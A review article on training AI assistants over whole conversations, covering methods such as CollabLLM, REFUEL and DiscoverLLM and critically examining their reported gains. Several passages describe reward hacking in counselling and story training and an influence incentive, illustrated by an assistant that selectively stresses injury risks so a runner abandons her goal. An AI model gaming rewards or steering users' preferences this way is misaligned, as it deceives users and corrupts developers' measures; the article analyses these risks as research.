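# Training AI assistants on whole conversations: gains in helpfulness and incentives to influence users

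## What does it mean to train an assistant on a whole conversation?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models (neural networks that continue a text) that developers have trained further to answer people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this further training, divides it into three parts: imitating sample answers, learning which answers people prefer, and practising on problems whose solutions a program can check. Preference training has mostly scored each reply using only that reply and the conversation before it. Training on a whole conversation also counts what happens afterwards, so a reply can earn credit because the user's next message built on it, or lose credit because an essay it helped write turned out badly.

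The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how researchers first succeeded with single replies and have since extended the same techniques to entire conversations. It is hard to tell how far commercial developers have followed, partly because, as Lambert notes, large technology companies often keep their leading methods to themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) still describes training on one reply at a time as typical, but the papers it cites for this are from 2024 and 2025.

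### The model as a policy

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in every situation. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) treats the transcript so far, ending with the user's latest message, as the situation and the assistant's whole next reply as the action. The user then answers, in a way that nobody can predict with certainty, and the longer transcript becomes the next situation. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, and a session is one continuous conversation. In this framework, the user is part of the environment that the policy can learn to act on.

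Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to improve such a policy when nobody can write down what a good reply is. OpenAI published the classic recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, whose methods it reused for ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own replies, between four and nine of them for each prompt. From the rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a number $r(x, y)$. The numbers have to fit the rankings in the following sense:

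$$P(y^{+} \text{ preferred to } y^{-}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to win the comparison, and a reply that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of winning.

In the last stage, the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The next prompt comes from a stored collection and doesn't depend on that answer, so this is a pure next-turn reward. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, because a model trained too hard to maximize a learned score begins to exploit the score's mistakes.

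Most of the optimising uses one of two methods, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or DPO (direct preference optimisation). PPO is a policy-gradient method that samples replies, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps so that replies with better-than-expected scores become more likely. DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, needs no separate reward model and trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies with a simple classification loss. Either method can be used with a reward that takes later turns into account, and *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses both in this way.

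### The return

What the policy maximises is the expected return, the sum of the rewards over $H$ turns:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

The reward at turn $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$ is an optional discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, all turns count equally. If $H = 1$, only $r_1$, the score of the current reply, remains, so next-turn training is a special case of the general formula.

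Suppose a user wants to run a marathon in ten weeks and asks for a training plan. The assistant can write a standard plan immediately or first ask how much she runs now. A rater scores each reply between 0 and 1 (the numbers here are invented). The immediate plan looks helpful and gets 0.8, but it starts far beyond what she can manage, so the next two turns are spent fixing it and score 0.3 and 0.5. The question gets only 0.4, but the two turns after it score 0.7 and 0.9. With $H = 1$, the plan wins by 0.8 to 0.4. With $H = 3$ and no discount, the question wins by 2.0 to 1.6. If later turns are discounted at $H = 3$, the question wins only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.62, so heavy discounting has much the same effect as a short horizon.

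It is hard for a rater who sees only the assistant's first reply to judge whether a clarifying question deserves a higher score than a direct answer. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues explain why in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. Users usually want a direct answer, and asking for details is better only when the assistant lacks the information to answer well. Which case applies depends on what the user says next and how the assistant uses it, and the rater sees neither. They also give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake in isolation but may be the first move of a sound strategy. They therefore ask for a preference between two complete conversations. The seller example also shows that a strategy that works over several turns may not be good for the other person.

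### Three things called horizon

Researchers use the word "horizon" for different quantities that often, but not always, go together. In a three-turn version of the marathon conversation, the assistant first asks how much the user runs. She says five kilometres twice a week. The assistant replies that ten weeks is short and suggests a half-marathon. She agrees, and the assistant writes the plan.

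Gao and colleagues point out that single-turn methods routinely train on long dialogues. These methods treat everything up to the user's last message as fixed context and optimise only the final reply, so the length of a training conversation is a poor guide to what the model learns to value. In the three-turn marathon example, they would train the model on the plan but not on the opening question. This also causes what Gao and colleagues call covariate shift. The earlier replies in the data come from another model, so the assistant practises continuing conversations that it would have steered differently, and it first faces the consequences of its own earlier replies when it is in use.

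The number of future turns that count toward a reply's score is a separate quantity. Wu and colleagues score a single reply by simulating up to $w$ further turns and judging the resulting conversation. With $w = 2$, the score of the opening question reflects the finished plan, while with $w = 0$ it reflects only the question itself and is an immediate reward.

Training methods also differ in how far back they assign credit. Baldo and colleagues trained a model for clinical counselling in conversations of up to four replies. Their reward model scored each reply using only the transcript up to that point, but the training procedure averaged the scores and applied the average to every reply in the conversation. In the marathon case, a high score for the plan would make the opening question more likely, even though the question's own score did not take the plan into account. Averaging also blurs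 the signal, because the plan is credited partly for the score of a question it could not have affected.

| Training set-up, applied to the marathon conversation | Turns in the conversation | Turns the scorer looks ahead | Replies that receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns as fixed context | 3 | 0 | the plan only |
| Wu and colleagues, $w = 2$, scoring the first reply | 3 | 2 | the opening question |
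| Baldo and colleagues, average score for all | 3 | 0 | all three |

REFUEL, a method from Gao and colleagues, is another way to use a single end-of-conversation score to evaluate a particular reply. It stops the transcript at some turn, has the model write two replies, continues both conversations to the end and compares the final scores. Because the two conversations are identical up to that turn, the difference in their scores estimates, without systematic error, how much better one reply was than the other.

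The distance that matters most for an assistant's incentives is from a reply to the last event that can still change that reply's reward, whether through look-ahead or shared credit. In the table's first row, the horizon in this strict sense is zero further turns, even though the conversation has three turns. In the other rows, it is two further turns for the opening question. The horizon can also extend past the end of a session if a later visit by the same user counts toward the reward.

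### Where the rewards come from, and how they go wrong

Looking ahead requires someone to play the user. Real people are too slow and expensive to answer several versions of the same conversation, so developers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user during training or testing. Wu and colleagues give their simulator a goal and instruct it to match the style of the user's earlier messages. The assistant learns what works on the simulator, and if the simulator is more patient or more easily persuaded than people are, the assistant learns to rely on those traits.

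An outcome reward is based on what happened at or after the end of the conversation. In the customer service example from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward stays at zero until a signal arrives that the task is complete, the issue is resolved or the customer has made a purchase. The purchase signal is the same whether the customer came to buy or the assistant talked them into it.

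A process reward, by contrast, scores single steps or turns, for instance whether a question was sensible to ask. The type of reward determines what gets scored, but not the horizon. The counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues scored every reply, which is a process reward, but still spread the credit over the whole conversation.

Each of these rewards only approximates what the developer wants, so a policy can raise its reward without improving in the way the developer intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues found that when they trained only on a reward model, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a separate experiment on creative writing, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. One such opening is harmless, but the repetition is a problem. In counselling,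 the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an external benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the last step. The benchmark is also only an estimate of quality, but it showed a decline that the reward model's score did not. The problem persisted in multi-turn training with a simulated patient and shared credit. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, and some of the same habits returned, such as asking several questions in one reply.

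Such habits are defects in the text, but a score can also rise because the user has changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal account of changing preferences and defines influence incentives by comparison with a system that does nothing. Informally, an objective carries an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it changes the user's preferences or beliefs from what they would have been with that system. The incentive is a property of the objective, and a particular assistant may not have learned to exert the influence, because training may never find the best policy. Unlike reward hacking, an influence incentive does not require a faulty measurement, since a user who has lowered her expectations may be as satisfied as her rating indicates.

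### Information, beliefs and preferences

Carroll and colleagues use the term "cognitive state" for everything that affects a person's evaluation of the assistant, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. That is enough for their mathematics, but it helps to separate information, beliefs and preferences when judging a conversation. Information is what the user has in front of her, such as a table of the distances runners usually cover before a marathon. A belief is what she takes to be true, such as that she could be ready in ten weeks. A preference is what she wants, such as to run the full distance this spring, or to run a half-marathon now and the full one next year.

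Both good teaching and manipulation can change all three. An assistant that teaches well shows her the usual distances, and she concludes that ten weeks is too short and decides she would rather enjoy a half-marathon than suffer through a marathon. A manipulative assistant picks out the most alarming facts about injuries, all of them true, until she believes the longer race is out of reach and no longer wants it. It can then give her an easier plan, which brings fewer complaints and better ratings. Both conversations end with the same choice and perhaps the same satisfied message, so neither a reward computed from the ending nor a measure of how much the user has changed can be used to distinguish them. Carroll and colleagues count both teaching a difficult concept and manipulating someone's preferences as influence, and note that either may take several steps. An assistant whose horizon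 is too short to learn one may therefore be unable to learn the other.

Next-turn training already takes some account of consequences, because a rater who prefers one reply to another is often predicting that it will serve the user better. Such predictions can be difficult. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI at first asked its contractors to judge whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because this took too much speculation about how people would use the text. Training on whole conversations replaces the prediction with an observed outcome, real or simulated, and the assistant is trained to maximise whichever outcome the developer chooses. For the runner, it might be her next message, the finished plan, her rating, her return the following day, or whether she is still running in a year. Some of these are hard to improve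 without helping her, while others improve just as well if she comes to want something easier. Training on single replies doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, since Carroll and colleagues construct cases in which a one-step horizon already rewards influencing the user.

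## How do multi-turn rewards teach an assistant to ask and collaborate?

A user asks an assistant to write out the dates in a spreadsheet in full. The first entry is 03/04, which could mean 3 April or 4 March, and the assistant can either guess or ask. Take some invented values. A sheet that is correct at the first attempt is worth 1 to her. A wrong sheet that she has to send back is worth 0.7 once corrected. A question costs her 0.1 but always leads to the correct sheet, so asking is worth 0.9. If a guess is right with probability $p$, guessing is worth

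$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.3p$$

and asking wins when $p$ is below 2/3. With no other clue, $p$ is 0.5, the guess is worth 0.85 and the assistant should ask. If she has just mentioned her office in Chicago and $p$ is 0.95, the guess is worth 0.985 and a question would waste her time.

The general rule is to ask when the chance of a mistake times the harm it would do exceeds the burden of the question. If wrong dates were more serious, so that a corrected sheet was worth only 0.4, asking would be better for any $p$ below 5/6. Decision theorists call the expected gain from asking the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and credits Rao and Daumé with using it to rank clarifying questions in 2018. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the assistant explicitly weigh the expected gain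 from a question against the effort it requires of the user. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds. Multi-turn training aims at similar behaviour, but the assistant learns it from how conversations turn out, without anyone calculating $p$.

A rater who sees only the next reply never sees the correction that follows a wrong guess, so she may prefer a guess to a question whatever the value of $p$. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why assistants so rarely asked. Their experiments, described below, give this explanation some support.

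### How CollabLLM scores a reply

CollabLLM, the method of Wu and colleagues, bases rewards on the simulated consequences of a response instead of a rater's impression of it. Each training conversation has a goal $g$ that only the simulated user knows. The goal is an existing article from the website Medium in the writing task, a programming problem with tests in the coding task, and a competition problem in the mathematics task. The assistant has to find out enough about $g$ through the conversation to produce the right result.

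The score for one reply is the multi-turn-aware reward:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $h_j$ is the transcript up to the user's $j$-th message, $m_j$ is the assistant's reply to it, and $f$ stands for the turns that might follow. $R^*$ scores the entire conversation, so the reward for a reply is the average score of the conversations that could result from it.

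Wu and colleagues build the conversation score from three parts:

$$R^* \approx S(\text{result}, y_g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

The function $S$ measures task success by comparing the result with a reference $y_g$. It measures how much wording a document shares with the original article, what fraction of tests a piece of code passes, or whether a mathematical answer is correct. The middle term is a penalty that grows with each token (a word or piece of a word) the user has to read or write, up to a maximum of 1. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a score between 0 and 1 that a language model gives for how interactive the assistant was.

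The weights strongly affect what the assistant learns. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens subtract 0.5 from the reward, half of what a fully correct solution adds. A question that spares the user one long, wrong draft can therefore raise the reward even if she would have got the right program in the end without it. For documents, which are naturally longer, the penalty per token is a fifth as large.

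The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions and give the bottom mark to one that asks few. The training can therefore reward a question directly, as well as for the better result it leads to, so a model that asks more questions afterward has not necessarily learned to look ahead.

Averaging over all possible futures is infeasible, so Wu and colleagues use forward sampling, which estimates the average from a few simulated continuations of at most $w$ turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. With their setting of $w = 2$ and three samples, this takes up to 12 extra messages for every candidate reply. They instruct the simulator to make vague requests at first to save effort, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and end the chat once the user's goal is met. The vague requests make questions worthwhile because they leave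 the assistant unsure what the user wants. If real users write fuller requests than the simulator does, guesses will be right more often and an assistant trained this way will ask too many questions.

One of their coding examples has the same structure as the spreadsheet example. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words with a particular software library. One reply is a complete program that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which she hadn't requested. The other asks which splitting method she wants and how to handle errors. A language model that judges helpfulness rates the program higher. On task success alone, both replies score zero, since the program is wrong and the question contains no program. Adding the length penalty and the interactivity score, still without simulating any future turns, puts the question slightly ahead. When the score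 includes two or three simulated turns, the question scores much higher, because by then the user has answered and the assistant has written what she wanted. Wu and colleagues picked this example to show the reward working as intended, so it illustrates the mechanism but not how often it works.

### From scores to a trained model

To create training data, Wu and colleagues have GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, write several replies to the same message. They rank the replies by multi-turn-aware reward. The best reply stays in the conversation, the simulated user responds, and the process repeats until the conversation ends. The best replies serve as examples to imitate, and pairs of better and worse replies as data for DPO. For each task, 500 conversations gave about 2,300 to 2,600 turns. They used this data to train a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

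Wu and colleagues then continued the training online, with PPO in one version and more DPO in another. In this stage, the small model itself takes part in the simulations. This matters because a question is only worth asking if the assistant can use the answer, and one that helps when GPT-4o writes the rest of the conversation may not help when a weaker model does. They report higher task scores in simulation and more satisfied users in a study with real people.

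The multi-turn-aware reward is assigned to a single reply, but it includes the value of the simulated turns that follow. A DPO pair from CollabLLM therefore looks just like one from ordinary next-turn training, even if the preferred reply won because of what a simulated user did two turns later. The reward is an estimate of the action value, or Q-value, which in reinforcement learning is the expected result of taking an action now and then carrying on as usual. An assistant that picks the reply with the highest Q-value at each turn is planning ahead, even though every training example concerns one reply. To learn how far ahead such a system plans, a developer has to find out how the scores were computed.

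The choice of training algorithm also affects how much an assistant learns to ask. CollabLLM computes each score for one particular goal. If the user in the spreadsheet example means 3 April, a guess of 3 April is right in every simulated future and 4 March is always wrong. The probability $p$ that a guess is right only enters through the many similar requests in the training data that have different goals behind them. PPO uses the size of the scores. Asking scores 0.1 less than guessing when the guess is right and 0.2 more when it is wrong, so the two choices break even at $p = 2/3$, which is the correct threshold. DPO uses only which reply won. The guess wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, so the threshold drops to 1/2, and training favours guessing between 1/2 and 2/3 even though asking is better on average. Simulated futures also vary for other reasons, which makes the difference between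 the algorithms less sharp, but a ranking always discards how much worse some mistakes are than others.

### Earlier ways to credit an early reply

Three methods from 2024 had already trained assistants on later turns. They are mostly of historical interest now, but they solve the credit problem in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues used short factual questions that people had typed into Google and that annotators had answered in different ways, such as questions about "football", which means different sports to different people. They simulated one user for each annotated answer. If the model asks a clarifying question, each simulated user replies according to their own reading, and the model then answers. If the model answers directly, every user gets the same answer. Both approaches are scored by the share of users who get the answer they expected, and the direct answer wins ties.

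This procedure averages over the possible readings before it ranks the replies, which avoids the distortion in the DPO example above. However, it penalizes a question only to break ties, and it gives rare readings the same weight as common ones. In the spreadsheet example, a guess would satisfy one of two simulated users and score 0.5, while a question followed by correct answers would score 1. The procedure would therefore favor asking even if 95% of real users meant the same date.

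Zhang and colleagues used these labels to train three small models that always asked a question first. They measured answer quality with F1, which compares the set of answers the model gives with the set the users expected. The models scored between 32.8 and 36.5. When a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences ranked the same candidate questions instead, the models scored between 28.3 and 30.9, and two of the three scored about the same as they had before preference training. Only the ranking differed, so this is fairly direct evidence that judgements of single replies are a poor way to pick useful questions.

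They also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. The one based on Llama 2 answered 44% of questions directly, and its decisions about when to do so were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices at the same rate. Its choices agreed with people's labels of which questions were ambiguous only slightly more often than random choices did (53.7% against 52.1%). A separate classifier matched those labels better, at 59.0%, but led to slightly worse answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that their model had learned to ask when a question would help it, so it didn't ask about an ambiguous question when it couldn't use the reply. The method covers only one clarifying question, so it cannot teach a model to ask a second one after a partial answer.

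Shani and colleagues used preferences between complete conversations in an algorithm called multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), in which the model competes against itself. A second network learns to predict from an unfinished transcript how likely the finished conversation is to be preferred, and training makes replies that raise this probability more likely. In the main experiment, the model played a teacher who had to discover how a simulated student liked to learn. With the larger of two models, Google's Gemini Ultra preferred the best MTPO variant's conversations to those of a single-turn baseline 95% of the time. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences, so the figure measures how well the model learned to produce conversations that Gemini Ultra prefers.

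The same experiment included a baseline that resembles CollabLLM's offline stage. It continued the conversation from each of two replies, labelled the reply that led to the better ending as preferred, and trained on these labels one turn at a time. MTPO still won 60% of its comparisons with the stronger version of this baseline. Shani and colleagues suggest that these labels become outdated as the policy changes during training, because they reflect how the old policy would have continued the conversation. Repeating the simulations with the current model, as Wu and colleagues do online, addresses this.

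REFUEL, the method of paired continuations from Gao and colleagues, needs no second network to estimate values. Training changes the relative likelihood of the two replies until the change matches the difference in their final scores. In five-turn conversations with a simulated user, GPT-4 compared the trained model with the model it started from. After one round of training, REFUEL's win rate was 54.6% at the first turn and 59.4% at the fifth. A version of DPO that also took later turns into account, but was trained on stored transcripts, started at 57.4% and fell to 49.2%. REFUEL did slightly worse on first replies and better later, as one would expect if the model had learned to give up some immediate approval for a better conversation.

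Wu and colleagues call earlier multi-turn methods, including MTPO and REFUEL, correlational because they see them as learning which replies tend to appear in successful conversations, while CollabLLM estimates a reply's causal effect by simulating alternatives. REFUEL also simulates what follows each of two alternative replies, so this description of it is unfair. CollabLLM differs by giving the user a hidden goal, penalizing replies that take up the user's time, and stopping simulations after two turns, which saves computation.

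### Training on groups of conversations

Several systems from 2026 have moved away from simulating a separate future for every candidate reply. Instead they use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model holds a group of complete conversations about the same task and learns from how they compare. Conversation $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

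where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. As in the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, all replies in a conversation share the credit. An early question gains because the conversations that contain it end better on average, and this takes many conversations to show up clearly. In exchange, the method needs neither a value network nor extra simulations at each turn. If all conversations in a group share one hidden goal, dividing by $\sigma_R$ also removes most of the information about how much a mistake cost, so the break-even point in the spreadsheet example again moves from 2/3 towards 1/2.

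In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train an assistant with GRPO and also teach it to predict what the user will say. In each round, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft it showed the user. After writing a draft, it predicts the user's reply, and if it expects a complaint, it revises the draft before showing it. During training, the simulated user also comments on the discarded drafts, and the assistant learns to predict those comments.

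Predicting the user's reply can make a question unnecessary. If a later row in the spreadsheet contains 25/04, the day must come first in the dates, and an assistant that imagines the user pointing this out can correct the draft itself. If nothing in the conversation answers the question, a prediction is only a guess, and the assistant should ask. On a mathematics task, the combined method reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for GRPO without prediction.

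The reward of Zeng and colleagues is task success minus 0.01 times a measure of user effort, which combines the number of turns with the length of the messages and cannot exceed 1. Effort therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.01 and mainly decides between conversations with equal task scores, whereas in CollabLLM it can cancel out a perfect result. The reward also does not score interactivity, so asking a question does not in itself raise the reward. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged the assistant to ask more, its task score fell in mathematics, coding and writing. This fits the arithmetic of the spreadsheet example, in which every question above the threshold is a loss. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, likewise reports that a model can have high accuracy without a good policy for when to ask and when to stop.

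| Method | What receives a score | How credit reaches a reply | What a question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The final answer for each reading | Average over simulated users with different readings | Nothing, except in a tie |
| Shani and colleagues | A pair of complete conversations | A network predicts the chance of being preferred | No separate charge |
| Gao and colleagues | A complete conversation | Difference between two continuations from one point | No separate charge |
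| Wu and colleagues | The conversation up to two turns after the reply | Average of three simulated continuations | Up to 1 in total for all tokens |
| Zeng and colleagues | A complete conversation | Equal credit for all replies, relative to the group | At most 0.01 in total for all effort |

Other recent rewards depend less on the final result. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains the simulator both to write the user's messages and to rate the assistant at every turn from the user's point of view. These ratings provide a simulated satisfaction signal. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software engineering, scores the clarifying questions themselves. It gives equal weight to whether the questions avoid what the request already says, are specific to the problem, can be answered by the user, and concern information that matters for success. The score does not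 use later turns, although earlier experiments on task success determined which kinds of information count most. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) derives rewards for single turns automatically.

### When the user's goal is not fixed

CollabLLM's simulated user can be vague, forgetful or mistaken, but its goal stays the same throughout the conversation. The simulator receives a document representing what would satisfy the user, and the assistant can't change it, so a clarifying question retrieves information that already exists. This setup can't represent the runner who gives up the marathon for a half-marathon, because the score for task success would still compare her plan with one for the full distance. The simulations therefore can't show whether CollabLLM's reward would favour an assistant that changes users' goals.

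Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DiscoverLLM* that people often don't know what they want until they see some options. A user may ask for an essay with an unusual tone but be unable to say which tone until she has rejected one draft as too emotional and another as too distant. To model this, they give a simulated user a tree of requirements that runs from general to specific. At first the simulated user knows only that she wants a poem about an animal. If the assistant offers a poem about a dog, she may realise that she wants a pet, and only then can she discover that it should be a cat. She can mention a requirement only after she has discovered it, so an open question such as "What type of pet?" may not help her.

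The reward for a reply is the number of requirements the user newly discovers because of it, minus a penalty of up to 1 for excessive length:

$$R(r_t) = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \text{length penalty}$$

$I_t$ is the set of requirements the user has discovered before the reply. This needs no look-ahead, because the simulator records the change in the user immediately. On these tasks, instructing a Llama model to help users discover their intentions made its results worse, mainly because it asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. A Qwen model with the same instructions offered concrete options and improved. Kim and colleagues give the same explanation for CollabLLM's weaker results on their tasks. The simulator assumes that users can't answer such questions, so we can't conclude from this result that questions work badly for people who already know what they want. For people who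 don't, offering two contrasting drafts may be the better way to ask what they want.

The simulated user's goal in DiscoverLLM can grow, but only along a tree that a language model derived in advance from an existing story, article or drawing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction and form their intentions entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. In the simulation, the assistant can only bring out wishes the user was already disposed to have, and the user never abandons a wish once she discovers it.

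## How large are the gains, and do they hold with real people?

Assistants do worse when users give their instructions a piece at a time than all at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this on existing benchmark tasks, such as writing a Python function or solving a word problem. They cut each instruction into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 90% when the whole instruction came in one message and 65% when it came in pieces. The paper's headline figure is a 39% drop, but falling from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of 28%, so the two figures must come from different ways of averaging.

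Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to separate ability from reliability. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 15%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but they did so less consistently. They tended to write a complete solution too early, guess the details they lacked, and then rely too heavily on that first attempt after receiving the real details. Laban and colleagues expect larger losses with real people because the simulation is idealised.

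The experiment covered models from the first half of 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Laban's team has since repeated the test on newer models, according to *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks.

Part of this loss can be recovered with a simple method that needs no reward for later turns. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes such a method, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on instructions given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model learns by imitation to wait while information is still arriving, and then to answer the last turn as it would have answered the complete instruction. However, the test favours waiting, because the simulated user keeps revealing pieces whether or not the assistant asks for them. A real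 user who thinks she has said everything will stop, so the assistant has to ask for anything missing.

### CollabLLM's results in simulation

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM, which rewards a reply based on how simulated conversations continue after it, on 100 articles, 600 programming problems and 200 competition math problems. GPT-4o-mini again played the user. They compared the trained model with the original Llama-3.1-8B and with the same original model prompted to ask clarifying questions. The table shows results for the online DPO version, which they use for their headline figures.

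| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics, correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Interactivity, documents (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, code | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| Tokens per conversation, documents | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
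| Tokens per conversation, code | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Tokens per conversation, mathematics | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as an 18.5% gain in task performance and a 46.3% gain in interactivity over the best baselines. Both figures are averages of relative gains, and the starting scores were low. In mathematics, the score rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, which is a relative gain of 32% but only eight more solved problems out of 200. The same four points would be a gain of only 5% for a model that started at 80%. The interactivity average seems to contain an error. The 36.4% gain reported for mathematics compares 60 with the original model's 44 rather than the prompted model's 46. With the stronger baseline, the average is about 44%.

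The published scores have no margins of error. If the two models' results in mathematics were independent samples, the four-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could easily produce it. The consistency of the results is better evidence of a gain, since all four trained versions of CollabLLM beat the prompted model on the task score in all three tasks, although in one case only by 35.2 to 35.0. Even the best version got more than four in five mathematics problems wrong, so it is hard to predict how much a far stronger model would gain from the same training.

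BLEU counts the short sequences of words that the finished document shares with the simulated user's goal article. A higher score suggests that the assistant drew out more of what the user wanted. It doesn't establish that the document is good, because a good essay in different words scores low and an incoherent text can match many phrases. The simulated user's answers also probably pass on some of the article's wording, despite instructions not to copy, and this could raise the score.

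Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assigns the interactivity score, and its instructions favour questions, as do those given to the judge in the training reward. The rise from 62 to 92 is therefore mainly evidence that training increased the behaviour it rewarded, not that users needed the extra questions.

A further experiment on documents gives better evidence that looking ahead matters. Wu and colleagues compared rewards built from the same three components (task success, length and interactivity), calculated either on the reply alone or with one to three simulated turns after it. Including the later turns gave better results on BLEU, length and interactivity. Both kinds of reward included interactivity, so that term alone can't explain the difference.

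### The price of needless questions

An assistant that asks more clarifying questions will also ask more of them when the request is clear. Wu and colleagues tested the coding-trained version of CollabLLM on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, with each question labeled as ambiguous or not. In one story, about a trip to the zoo with grandparents, the question is where "they" went when they left, which could mean when they left the zoo or when they left the child.

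| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

Wu and colleagues average the accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions with equal weight. CollabLLM does best on this measure, with 62.6% against 55.5% for GPT-4o and 53.3% for the original Llama, though GPT-4o is slightly ahead on F1, another way to combine the results. The equal weighting matters a great deal because CollabLLM gains 36.6 points over the original model on ambiguous questions but loses 18.1 on clear ones. It therefore makes more correct decisions than the original overall only if more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

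The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the spreadsheet example, a needless question reduced the value to the user by 0.1, while guessing between two equally likely dates was worth 0.05 less than asking. With those invented values, about half of all requests would have to be ambiguous before this change in behaviour did more good than harm. An assistant that answers mostly clear requests could easily be worse after such training, even though it has become better at spotting unclear ones.

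### What 201 people reported

Wu and colleagues also asked 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an AI assistant. Each participant worked with one of the three models from the simulated tests, without knowing which. They exchanged at least eight messages with it, rated the interaction every three exchanges, and at the end rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

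CollabLLM mainly increased the share of participants who gave their document top marks. With CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 to 10, compared with 39.3% with the original model. The shares who rated it at least good were closer, at 91.4% and 88.5%. The difference in top marks is 17.6 percentage points, which matches the headline figure for satisfaction. That figure may therefore describe how many more people gave top marks, and not a rise in the average rating. Wu and colleagues don't explain the calculation.

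The published percentages are consistent with group sizes of 58 for CollabLLM and 61 for the original model. If those sizes are right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of top marks runs from about zero to 35 percentage points. The result is encouraging, but a second study of the same size could plausibly find a much smaller effect.

The time saving is the only gain in this study that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. CollabLLM's users were also 15.6% faster than those of the prompted model, so the prompt to ask questions made people about 6% slower than no prompt. Participants complained that the prompted model kept repeating its questions. They had a milder form of the same complaint about CollabLLM, that it asked for information they had already given. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study could not show whether a good question lets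 people finish in fewer. The saving must come from quicker exchanges, perhaps because there was less to read.

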